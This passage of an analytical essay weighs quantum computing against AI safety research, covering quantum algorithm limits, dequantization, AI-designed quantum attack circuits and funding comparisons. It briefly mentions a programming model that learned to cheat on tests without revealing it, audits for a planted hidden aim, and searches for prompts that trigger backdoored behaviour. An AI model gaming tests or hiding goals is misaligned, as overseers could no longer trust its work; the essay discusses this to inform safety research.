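| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
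| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

These are lower limits. For simulated annealing, an optimisation method whose quantum version has a quadratic speedup, the break-even time against one processor was 320 days. Faster hardware would help, but it would have to be much faster. With Toffoli gates ten times quicker, the quantum version would still need 8.8 years to overtake a thousand processors, and gates a thousand times quicker would cut this to 7.7 hours. Some hardware is slower. The neutral-atom designs with the lowest qubit counts for code-breaking take about a millisecond per round of error correction, a thousand times longer than Babbush and colleagues assumed. If the gates in these designs slowed in proportion, the 2.4 hours in the table would become about 280 years.

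Other researchers agree about what practical advantage requires. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a US government workshop report, concludes that quantum operations are unlikely ever to be faster than ordinary ones, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made deliberately optimistic assumptions about quantum hardware and still found that many often-cited applications would need much better algorithms. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) still lists optimisation as a goal, but among the uses hoped for eventually, on machines that can perform a billion to a trillion operations. Babbush and colleagues leave open whether some quantum methods without proven guarantees could achieve more than a quadratic speedup on certain optimisation problems, though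 they call this speculative. The question about annealing therefore deserved a more cautious answer than it got.

Even a fast quantum search would be the wrong tool for training a neural network. A toy network with 300 weights, each limited to two values, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings. Grover's algorithm would need about 10⁴⁵ rounds to find the best one, roughly the square root of the number of tries a blind search would need. Developers can train networks with billions of weights because they calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the network's errors, make the change, and repeat. A quantum method would have to beat that procedure, and Grover's algorithm would be far slower.

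### Loading the data and reading the answer

Quantum machine learning offers a different route to a large gain. In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, which appear throughout statistics and machine learning. Its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, whereas an ordinary computer needs at least one step per unknown just to write down the solution. The algorithm avoids this limit because it starts with data in superposition and leaves the solution in the amplitudes of a quantum state.

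AI training data, such as text, images and measurements, is stored on ordinary disks and would have to be loaded into a quantum computer. Even with the ability to look up entries in superposition, preparing a quantum state from an arbitrary list of n numbers takes at least about √n steps. Tang (2019), in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, warns that this loading time can make the quantum algorithm as slow as an ordinary one. The usual proposal for providing such lookups is quantum random access memory, or QRAM, a device that would hold the whole dataset. According to Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, a large QRAM would need so many ordinary processors to control it and correct its errors that those processors could often solve the problem themselves.

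Getting the answer out is no easier, because each measurement gives only one entry at random. Recovering the full list requires repeating the calculation at least about as many times as the list has entries. This limit is acceptable when the question has a short answer, such as the total heat given off by an electrical network, but it makes reading out the trillion weights of a trained model infeasible.

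### Dequantization

For a time, one quantum algorithm seemed to avoid all of these problems. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed it to recommend products to users. It relied on storing the data in a specific way that let a quantum computer load it quickly, and reading the answer was easy because the algorithm had to output only one good recommendation. It was exponentially faster than any non-quantum method then known.

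Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student of Scott Aaronson's, tried to prove that no ordinary computer could match the quantum recommendation algorithm. Tang instead found an ordinary algorithm for the same task, as Aaronson reported in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*. Tang (2018) describes the algorithm in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*. It works on a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. People's tastes tend to fall into a small number of types, so a few patterns account for most of the table. The data structure that lets a quantum computer load a row also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with probability proportional to their squares. An ordinary computer can take a small sample of rows chosen this way, work out the main patterns, and draw a recommendation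 from them without reading the whole table.

The exponential advantage had come from the way the data was stored. Researchers soon dequantized several other quantum machine learning methods, meaning that they replaced them with comparable ordinary algorithms. Tang proposed that if a comparison assumes the quantum algorithm's data is already loaded, it should, to be fair, also assume that the ordinary algorithm can sample from the same data.

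Dequantization removed the exponential gap but left a smaller one. Tang's original algorithm was much too slow to use because its running time included a quantity raised to the 24th power. Others improved on it, and in October 2026 Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues showed in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* how far such improvements can go. An AI model found the central proof, and the researchers checked it. They measured how many times an algorithm has to query the stored data. In the worst case, an ordinary algorithm needs about the fourth power of the number of queries that a quantum algorithm needs. For some tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, a quantum computer would need roughly 100 queries and an ordinary one 100 million, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

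This is good news for quantum computing, because Babbush and colleagues considered a quartic gain promising. However, Chakrabarti and colleagues do not count the work of building the data structure. In their worst cases, an ordinary computer does no better than reading the whole table, and loading the table for a quantum computer also requires reading all of it. The quantum computer can therefore be faster only if it uses the same stored data many times and somebody can build the QRAM to hold it. Moreover, the result concerns the hardest tables mathematicians can construct, and the tables that arise in practice may be much easier for ordinary methods.

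### A large saving in memory

The strongest positive result of 2026, from Zhao and colleagues, does not need QRAM. In their method, a quantum computer reads the data one item at a time, rotating its quantum state very slightly for each item and then discarding the item. Together, enough of these rotations closely approximate an operation that queries all the data in superposition. This takes many samples, since an algorithm that queries the data ten times needs about a hundred times as many as one that queries it once. They proved that a small quantum computer can use this method to sort items into two classes or find the main pattern in a dataset, and that an ordinary computer reading the same stream needs exponentially more memory to do as well.

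The researchers tested the idea on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Their simulations suggest that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match ordinary methods that use between 10,000 and a million times as much memory. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. The quantum method works on any dataset that meets certain conditions, whereas earlier claims of a quantum advantage in machine learning often relied on contrived problems.

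But the proven saving is in memory, and AI developers can usually buy enough of it. An ordinary computer with room for the whole dataset takes about as long as the quantum one, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the ordinary computer may be faster in practice. A billion numbers at the usual precision take up about four gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. The quantum computer would need at least a billion samples, and processing that many one after another at 17 milliseconds each would take about 197 days. Processing many in parallel could save time, but nobody has worked out how much.

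The comparison also leaves out the neural networks that people now use to classify text. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, one of the researchers writes that the results do not imply any immediate use for large language models. The method is better suited to experiments that produce more data than anyone can store. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, generates petabytes per hour, and physicists keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand.

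### The 2019 conclusion and today's neural networks

Part of the reasoning behind the 2019 conclusion is out of date. Sevilla and Moreno set active oversight aside because most safety research at the time focused on incentive design. Many safety researchers now audit and monitor trained models, and some of their methods depend on seeing inside the model. If large models ran in superposition, auditors would be almost as limited as the team in Marks and colleagues' exercise that could only converse with the model. They could still stop the computation partway and measure it, but each run would reveal only a fragment of its state.

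Safety researchers now learn a great deal by experimenting on real models, so the idea that their field is waiting for a precise statement of its problem is also out of date. More computing power lets them run more experiments. A compute overhang would therefore help them today, and would help AI developers too.

The conclusion still holds, but mainly because quantum computers are unlikely to provide the overhang. None of the results above contradicts Lu Zhaoyang's remark that no accepted quantum algorithm speeds up the training of large language models. Today's models run on ordinary chips, and their developers can copy and inspect every number inside them. If a model used a quantum computer for a special calculation, an overseer could still read the calculation's inputs and outputs.

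Quantum computers would not make such models much easier to check either. Suppose an auditor is searching a trillion candidate prompts for one that triggers hidden bad behaviour. Grover's algorithm would cut the number of tests to about a million, but each test would require running the whole model on the quantum computer. A small language model with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for each word. Even if each multiplication took only one Toffoli gate, when it would really take far more, one test on one word would take two days and the full search about 5,400 years. Under equally generous assumptions, a thousand ordinary processor cores could test all trillion prompts in about ten years. In practice, an auditor would use clues from inside the model to narrow the search, and those clues are available only because the model runs on ordinary hardware.

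Sevilla and Moreno also asked whether quantum simulation might lead to better materials for ordinary computer chips. This is a more plausible way for quantum computing to speed up AI than any known quantum algorithm for machine learning. Progress would be slow, because manufacturers would have to learn to make chips from the new materials. Better chips would also give developers more of the kind of computing power they already have, so safety researchers could respond without learning quantum mechanics.

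A new algorithm could still overturn the conclusion. It would have to provide much more than a quadratic speedup in training or running large neural networks, including the time to load data and read out results, and it would have to beat thousands of ordinary processors working together. An exponential saving in memory could also overturn the conclusion if somebody extended it from simple classifiers to language models, because memory limits the size of the models developers can run. A breakthrough in error correction that made quantum gates a thousand times faster would make even some quadratic speedups useful.

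Quantum computing would matter most to safety researchers if a competitive AI system did much of its reasoning in superposition. No such system is in prospect, but auditing one would require new methods that few people other than quantum physicists and computer scientists could develop. Someone trained in quantum computing could prepare by studying how to audit a quantum program without measuring its whole state.

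## Whether AI progress makes quantum research less or more urgent

Quantum computers are unlikely to change AI soon, but AI systems may be able to do most quantum research within a decade or so. If they can, a physicist who works on it today may bring the results forward only slightly, which weakens the case for building quantum computers now. But AI systems can also help design attacks on encryption, which makes protecting it more urgent.

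### The argument from order of arrival

Suppose AI systems learn to do research before anyone finishes a useful quantum computer. They could then complete the remaining quantum research quickly, and the years people had already put in would make little difference to the finishing date. But developers need the results of safety research before they rely on such systems. Someone who could work in either field should therefore choose safety now and leave quantum computing until it takes less effort.

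A simple model shows how much a future AI speedup could reduce the time saved by starting quantum research now. Suppose a project needs 20 years of research at today's pace, and AI makes research ten times faster from year 10 onwards. A team that starts now has ten years of work left in year 10, completes it in one, and finishes in year 11. A team that waits until year 10 completes all 20 years of work in two and finishes in year 12. Starting ten years earlier brings the result forward by only one year, compared with ten years without AI.

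The table gives the number of years gained by starting now rather than waiting for AI.

| AI arrives in | Pace doubles | Pace rises tenfold | Pace rises fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Year 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Year 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Year 25 | 15 | 7 | 5.4 |

If AI arrives before the early team finishes, the gain is T/m years, so the multiplier matters as much as the date. If AI arrives in year 25, the early team has already finished in year 20 without it, and the other team cannot catch up even with a fiftyfold increase in pace.

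The table also treats the date as known. If there is instead an even chance that AI speeds up the work tenfold in year 10 and an even chance that it never speeds it up at all, the ten-year head start gains one year with the speedup and ten without it, or 5.5 on average. Someone who is only half convinced that AI will automate research should therefore discount early quantum work by about half, rather than by the nine-tenths that would apply if the speedup were certain.

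Safety research has a deadline. Suppose a safety project needs eight years of work and developers will hand their research over to AI in year 10. A team that starts now finishes two years early, while one that starts in year 3 still has a year of work left at the deadline. If AI then made the work ten times faster, the late team could finish in another five weeks, but only if developers would wait and people could trust safety research done by the systems whose safety is in doubt. If either condition fails, the three-year delay does far more harm than any delay in the quantum project.

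Vulnerable encryption also has to be replaced by a deadline, so the order in which AI and quantum computers are expected to arrive is a reason to postpone building quantum computers, but not defending against them.

### How soon AI might do the research

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In July 2026, the forecast from users of the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A 20-year project started now would be barely under way on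 the earliest of these dates and finished before the latest.

Current AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases studied. Agents do better when a computer can check each attempt, as it can for many problems in mathematics and circuit design. The multiplier in the model is therefore unlikely to be the same for every kind of work.

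### Laboratory work

Much quantum research consists of making devices, cooling them, measuring them and finding out why they don't work as expected. An AI system might suggest ten explanations in a minute for the hourly bursts of errors that puzzled Google's team, but the team would still have to run the machine for hours to test each one, and perhaps make a new chip.

Suppose half of the quantum project is laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the other half ten times as fast. Each remaining year of work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, so the pace rises about 1.8-fold. Even if AI did its half instantly, the pace would only double. A ten-year head start would therefore save 5.5 years, compared with one year if AI sped up all the work tenfold, so the case for waiting is much weaker.

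Under the same assumptions, a year of laboratory work done now saves a full year later, while a year of theory saves five weeks. A quantum researcher who expects rapid progress in AI should therefore favour experiments over algorithm design, provided the experiments do not depend on theory that nobody has worked out yet. The share of work that AI cannot speed up may be less than half, since AI can help choose more informative experiments and run automated equipment.

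### Automated safety research

AI developers are also automating their own research, so the same discount may apply to safety. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the figure covers AI research in general, not just safety. But safety researchers also spend much of their time writing code, training models and running tests, so they can probably automate many of the same tasks.

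A safety problem that will not matter until well after AI can do research loses urgency for the same reason as quantum computing does. The problems that remain urgent are the ones people must solve before they delegate the research, such as how to tell whether an AI researcher is honest. If a developer gave safety research to a model like the programming model that learned to cheat without writing about it, the work might pass every test without solving the problem.

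Checking results may limit the pace of research even if the AI doing the research is honest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, one with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The model took a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, because it needs far too much data for anyone to run. Another of the model's attacks was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

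Researchers cannot check most claims about an AI model's aims by running a program. Marks and colleagues could score their auditors only because they had planted the hidden aim themselves. If checking makes up half of safety research and only people can do it, AI could at most double the pace of the field, as in the laboratory example. Early safety work would then keep much of its value even if AI fully automated the rest of the field.

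### AI-designed circuits for quantum attacks

Designing quantum circuits for breaking encryption is a task well suited to AI, because ordinary computers can check much of the work. In March 2026, Google withheld its circuit for attacking elliptic-curve keys but released the software that verified it. Eigen Labs, a blockchain developer, used this software to launch a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, on 30 May. More than 100 people contributed, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

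The contestants and their AI agents worked on a circuit that adds two points on the curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum, an operation that Shor's algorithm repeats many times. A circuit's score was its number of logical qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. The software tested each circuit on 9,024 inputs to check that it gave the right answer, returned its working qubits to zero and left no stray phases that would spoil the interference.

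*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score had fallen by 86% by 26 July, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. Much of that drop came from catching up with Google's circuit, which was far better than the starting one. The contest was also easier than the real task, because one of the two points was an ordinary input and not in superposition. Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to a full attack, which raised its requirements to 1,162 logical qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates per addition. With an allowance for occasional wrong answers, the adapted circuit's score is about a third lower than Google's, although the two teams count resources differently.

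AI agents did much of the searching and testing, but people provided at least one important idea. Other researchers had already published an efficient way to record the steps of a division and replay them. In the contest's records, no agent applied this method to elliptic curves until Schrottenloher published a detailed version for them. Agents then quickly built and refined it. Schrottenloher's paper came out only days after the contest began, so agents might have made the connection themselves given more time.

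AI played a larger part in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). Gidney's 2025 attack works through about 20,000 small primes one at a time, with a table lookup for each. Li and colleagues share each lookup among up to 24 primes and rearrange the arithmetic to limit the extra qubits this requires. One version needs 2,433 logical qubits and 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 1,435 qubits and 6.4 billion gates in Gidney's published configuration. Li and colleagues state that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the main improvements and that they checked the proofs and circuits themselves. Sharma and Lau independently shared lookups among up to eight primes, so researchers would probably have made part of the saving without this project.

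For RSA, the improvement is mainly in running time. Li and colleagues' smallest circuit needs 1,306 logical qubits, only 17 fewer than Gidney's smallest. For elliptic curves, the contest also produced smaller circuits. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described one with 893 qubits that stays within Google's limit on Toffoli gates. Google's own design uses 1,175. If the physical machine shrank by the same 24% and qubit counts double every two years, someone could build it about nine months sooner.

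Nobody has shown that the physical machine would shrink that much. The contest did not count the qubits needed for error correction. Li and colleagues' design also uses more of the simpler two-qubit operations, up to nearly 90 for each Toffoli gate compared with about 13 in their smallest circuit. These extra operations could cancel some of the gain. Eli Ben-Sasson, head of the cryptography company StarkWare, told The Block that if an attack now needs half the resources, every forecast of when it will arrive must move earlier. He is right about the direction, but a calculation like the one above suggests a change of months.

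A faster attack could matter more once a quantum computer capable of running it exists. If better circuits let a thief forge a pending Bitcoin payment in six minutes instead of nine, the chance of finishing before the network confirms the original payment would rise from 41% to 55%.

### What Anthropic found in November 2026

AI can also help attack the encryption meant to replace RSA. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with results from unreleased Claude models. Four days later, Membrey (2026) wrote in *AI and encryption*, a commentary for Fortune, that the new encryption was not broken but could be. According to the headline, Anthropic had made "Q-Day", the arrival of a code-breaking quantum computer, feel a lot closer. Membrey is chief research officer at ExpressVPN, which uses post-quantum encryption in its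 product.

The main finding is an attack on the new encryption that requires a quantum computer. The attack does not make such a computer easier to build, and it does not affect RSA. It applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, it solves some problems on these lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

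An attack whose number of steps grows more slowly with problem size helps an attacker only if the problem is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, while a new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ n)². The new attack takes far more steps than the old one at n = 256 (2⁶⁴⁰ against 2²⁵⁶), but far fewer at n = 4,096 (2¹⁴⁴⁰ against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶).

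The sizes in use are much too small for Anthropic's attack to help. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The designers also strengthen these schemes by adding blocks of a fixed size, whereas the attack gains its advantage when the blocks get larger. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

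The finding matters more for confidence in the new encryption than for the date of Q-Day. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices but more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers support. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon. A security engineer quoted in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* pointed out that such work is difficult to check because the machines it is meant for do not exist.

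Even so, the review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advise organisations to keep replacing their old encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. This is sensible because a far smaller quantum computer could break RSA or elliptic curves. Both also recommend systems that let engineers replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest. The review group wants NIST to standardise schemes based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

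Attacks that run on ordinary computers are the more immediate concern, because nobody has to wait for quantum hardware to use them. Anthropic reported no new attack of this kind on lattice encryption in November, though IT-Administrator mentions recent ones, only slightly faster than exponential, that build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. In July, however, Anthropic had reported one on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate in NIST's contest for new signature schemes. The model Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. This cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher guiding the model was not an expert in lattices.

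Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions are still impractical to break. But a similar attack on ML-KEM would expose much of the world's web traffic before anyone had built a capable quantum computer. AI has therefore made it more urgent to test the new schemes and prepare replacements. Cryptographers with access to strong AI models can do this work, and better qubits would not help them.

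### Waiting until quantum computers prove useful

Another argument for waiting does not depend on AI. The computational quantum chemist who replied to Huber thought funding could wait until quantum computers had proved useful, because there would be plenty of warning. Colleagues in the chemist's field commonly thought quantum computing was overhyped and due for a crash.

Huber had worked on algorithms for today's noisy machines and agreed that their near-term prospects looked poor. But he had spoken to someone who expected a breakthrough comparable to GPT within a decade. He thought action on the rivalry between China and the West would be most effective now, and that the need to act on encryption was already clear.

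AI makes the chemist's warning less reliable. Suppose the first useful quantum computer and the first one that can break encryption are five years of research apart. If AI speeds up all of that research tenfold, the warning shrinks to six months. If half of the research is laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, the warning is two years and nine months long. The hospital in the earlier example needed five years to replace its encryption. AI might help it find vulnerable software and rewrite some of it, but the hospital would still have to wait for suppliers to certify and deliver new equipment.

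Waiting does much less harm in quantum simulation. A donor who wants better catalysts can let others find out whether quantum computers are useful for chemistry, and the only loss is that the catalysts may arrive later than they would have with an earlier grant. This works because companies and governments are already paying for the machines. If every donor and government waited, nobody would find out. Huber's proposal for more contact between Chinese and Western researchers is harder to postpone, since people take years to build trust and AI can do little to speed that up.

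## What one more researcher or dollar adds in each field

Whether a donor can leave quantum computing to others depends partly on how much money and how many people each field already has. The relevant measure is marginal value, the good that one more dollar or researcher would do. A field can do a great deal of good overall while an extra dollar adds almost nothing, because the best projects are already funded.

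### How the three factors multiply

Huber judged quantum problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. The careers charity 80,000 Hours defines these factors so that people can multiply them:

- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in the field's resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

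Multiplying the factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving a problem completely would save 10,000 lives, so solving 1% of it saves 100. If a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, that increase saves ten lives. In a field that spends $50 million a year, the increase costs $500,000, or $50,000 per life. In a field that spends $5 billion, it costs $50 million, or $5 million per life.

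The factors have to be multiplied, because someone who scores each out of ten and adds the scores can rank a problem highly even when extra work on it would achieve nothing.

### Logarithmic returns

The simplest assumption about diminishing returns is that every doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If S is the field's spending, the good it does is then, apart from a constant,

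V = w × ln S

where w is the field's weight, which combines importance and tractability. Each doubling adds w × ln 2, or about 0.69w. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this curve:

dV/dS = w/S

An extra dollar does equal good in fields A and B when w(A)/S(A) = w(B)/S(B), where w is a field's weight and S is the spending on it. If spending on field A is 25 times that on field B, A needs 25 times the weight for an extra dollar to do as much good there.

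Quantum hardware may not follow this curve. A half-built fault-tolerant computer does not do half of the useful calculations, so returns may rise until a machine works and fall only afterwards. More spending on replacing vulnerable encryption achieves nothing once every organisation has finished. The formula also fails for a field with almost no money, since it gives the first dollar infinite value.

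Returns can diminish at other rates. A field's weight is what an extra dollar would achieve there if both fields spent the same amount. For an extra dollar to achieve as much in a field with 25 times the spending, that field's weight must be only five times as large if the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, but 625 times as large if it is inversely proportional to the square.

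A grant's effect also depends on how other funders react. If a company would have paid for an experiment anyway, a donor who pays for it only frees the company's money for other uses. But a grant can also attract money by showing that an idea works.

### Money and people in quantum technology

Ivezic's *QED-C Reports $1.9 Billion Quantum Market as Venture Capital Nearly Triples* (2026) summarizes the yearly count by the Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an industry body. By that count, governments made $12.7 billion in new commitments to quantum technology in 2025, 310% more than in 2024, bringing their cumulative total to an estimated $56.7 billion. Venture capitalists invested another $4.9 billion that year.

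McKinsey (2026), a consultancy, puts investment in quantum start-ups in the same year at $12.6 billion, 90% of it in quantum computing. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) explains that the total is much higher partly because it includes money that companies raised on the stock market. According to McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge*, about $12.3 billion of the total was private, compared with $1 billion to $2 billion a year from 2021 to 2024.

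None of these totals measures a single year's spending, because governments announce programmes that last five or ten years and start-ups take years to spend what they raise. Announcements also vary widely from year to year. McKinsey's *Quantum technology investment hits a ‘magic moment’* counts $11.4 billion in new government money in 2023 and $1.8 billion in 2024, while QED-C's growth rate implies about $3.1 billion for 2024. The cumulative total includes $15.3 billion for China, which Ivezic considers unreliable because it may count some national and provincial programmes twice. Chao-Yang Lu, a physicist at the University of Science and Technology of China, has suggested that Chinese spending may be about a third of the publicised figures.

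A rough annual figure depends on how many years the money is assumed to cover. Spreading the $56.7 billion of public money over ten years and the private money from 2025 over four gives about $9 billion a year. Counting only a third of the Chinese money, spreading the public total over 15 years and allowing $1 billion a year for private spending gives about $4 billion. Treating all government commitments and private investment from 2025 as one year's spending gives $25 billion. These estimates cover sensing and communication as well as computing, but leave out most of what large companies such as Google and IBM spend on their own research.

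QED-C counts about 16,500 people at companies that work only on quantum technology, 14% more than a year earlier. The total includes sales and operations staff but leaves out university researchers and the quantum teams of larger companies.

### Money and people in AI safety

The best public tally of AI safety grants is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Its figures for individual funders add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others.

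Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder and accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, which is more than half. That figure is its planned spending on catastrophic risks, and some of it may not go to AI safety. When Manifund last checked, Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026, and the funder had announced at least $240 million more that the database did not include. The total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

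Grants are also only part of AI safety funding. AI developers employ safety researchers but rarely publish what these teams cost. Total spending in 2026 is plausibly between $1 billion and $4 billion, with a middle estimate of $2 billion, though the amount included for company teams is a guess.

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports that organisations describing their work as AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance and policy in 2025, with the total growing by about 25% a year. A broader estimate from 80,000 Hours, which includes researchers at AI companies and universities, is several thousand.

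If grants roughly triple in a year while staff numbers grow by a quarter, qualified people are likely to become scarcer relative to money. Funders are already paying to recruit them. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, had made 95 career transition grants by November 2026, averaging about $59,000 each, though some may have gone to people moving into biosecurity.

Small projects can still go short of money. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme run by Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money paid for only 33. The value of an extra dollar also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* estimates that the organisation can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main backer. One reason is that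 Good Ventures is not well placed to support some groups. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Still, a single figure for the whole field would hide any such difference.

### Money and people in post-quantum security

Spending on post-quantum security is harder to measure because organisations pay for most of it from their ordinary technology budgets. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing vulnerable encryption in US federal systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is roughly $700 million a year for one government, so worldwide spending could plausibly be between $1 billion and $10 billion a year.

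Research on the new encryption schemes, and on attacks against them, is far smaller. There is no reliable count of the people who do it. At $200,000 per person, 500 full-time researchers would cost $100 million a year, and 250 to 1,500 would cost $50 million to $300 million. These headcounts are assumptions, so results that depend on them are only illustrative.

### A like-for-like comparison

AI development is much larger than any of these fields. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but the total leaves out spending by every other AI developer.

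If returns are logarithmic, dividing one field's spending by another's gives how much more weight the first field needs for an extra dollar to do as much good there as in the second. The low and high columns use the ends of the spending ranges, except for AI development, which stays at $725 billion.

| Comparison | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight AI development needs, relative to quantum development | 29 times | 81 times | 181 times |
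| Weight AI safety needs, relative to post-quantum research | 3 times | 20 times | 80 times |
| Weight AI safety needs, relative to post-quantum research and deployment together | 0.1 times | 0.5 times | 4 times |
| Weight quantum development needs, relative to AI safety | 1 time | 4.5 times | 25 times |

A donor who gives AI safety 100 times the weight of post-quantum research should fund AI safety whichever headcount in the range is right for post-quantum research. A donor who gives it ten times the weight needs a better estimate of that headcount. Counting deployment work makes AI safety look relatively neglected, but a cryptographer who wants to test the new schemes shouldn't count it, because replacing a hospital's scanners doesn't help find flaws in ML-KEM.

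Current spending alone cannot determine whether a field should get more money. If faster AI development does more harm than good, for example, it would not be worth funding, however little is spent on it now.

The last row applies to the graduate student with two offers, for whom headcount is a better measure than funding. With 16,500 people in quantum companies and 1,100 in AI safety, quantum work would have to matter 15 times as much for her to add equal value in either field. If 3,000 people work on AI safety, quantum work would have to matter 5.5 times as much. Counting quantum researchers at universities would raise both multiples, and her personal fit with each job could outweigh the difference.

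The weights have to come from estimates of what each field can achieve. Suppose that quantum computers will eventually be worth $100 billion a year and that 1% more spending, or $90 million, brings that benefit forward by a week. That week is worth about $1.9 billion, or $21 per dollar spent. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe costing $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output, and that doubling AI safety spending would cut the chance from 1% to 0.9%. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, a 1% increase, or $20 million, achieves about 1.4% of what a doubling would. That lowers the chance by about one in 70,000, which is worth about $1.4 billion, or $72 per dollar spent.

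On those figures, a dollar for AI safety does more than three times as much good as a dollar for quantum computing. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, with everything else unchanged, the dollar for quantum computing does about three times as much. Two other adjustments favour AI safety. An even chance that AI will soon take over quantum research could cut the $21 for quantum computing to about $12, as in the earlier example of a ten-year head start. The loss from a catastrophe that killed everyone would also far exceed a year's output, especially if future generations count. Someone who doubts that safety research works should reduce its value in proportion to that doubt. These judgements can change the answer more than the remaining uncertainty about spending does.

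### Sevilla's advice to donors in 2019

Jaime Sevilla made a broader but less numerical assessment in 2019, in the report he shared on the EA Forum. He wrote it for a philanthropist who cares most about the long-term future and wants to know which quantum research to fund. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the Effective Altruism Foundation supported him financially.

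The report took about 80 hours. Sevilla spent two days summarising what he already knew about quantum computing and AI, which he had studied for about a month. He spent three days on encryption, relying mainly on a NIST report, three on simulation, and two on industrial uses and basic science. He made an educated guess on a final set of strategic questions, without detailed research. For most topics, he considered how much quantum computing might matter, who was already working on it and whether a donor's money would make a difference.

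He found little for a donor to do in most areas:

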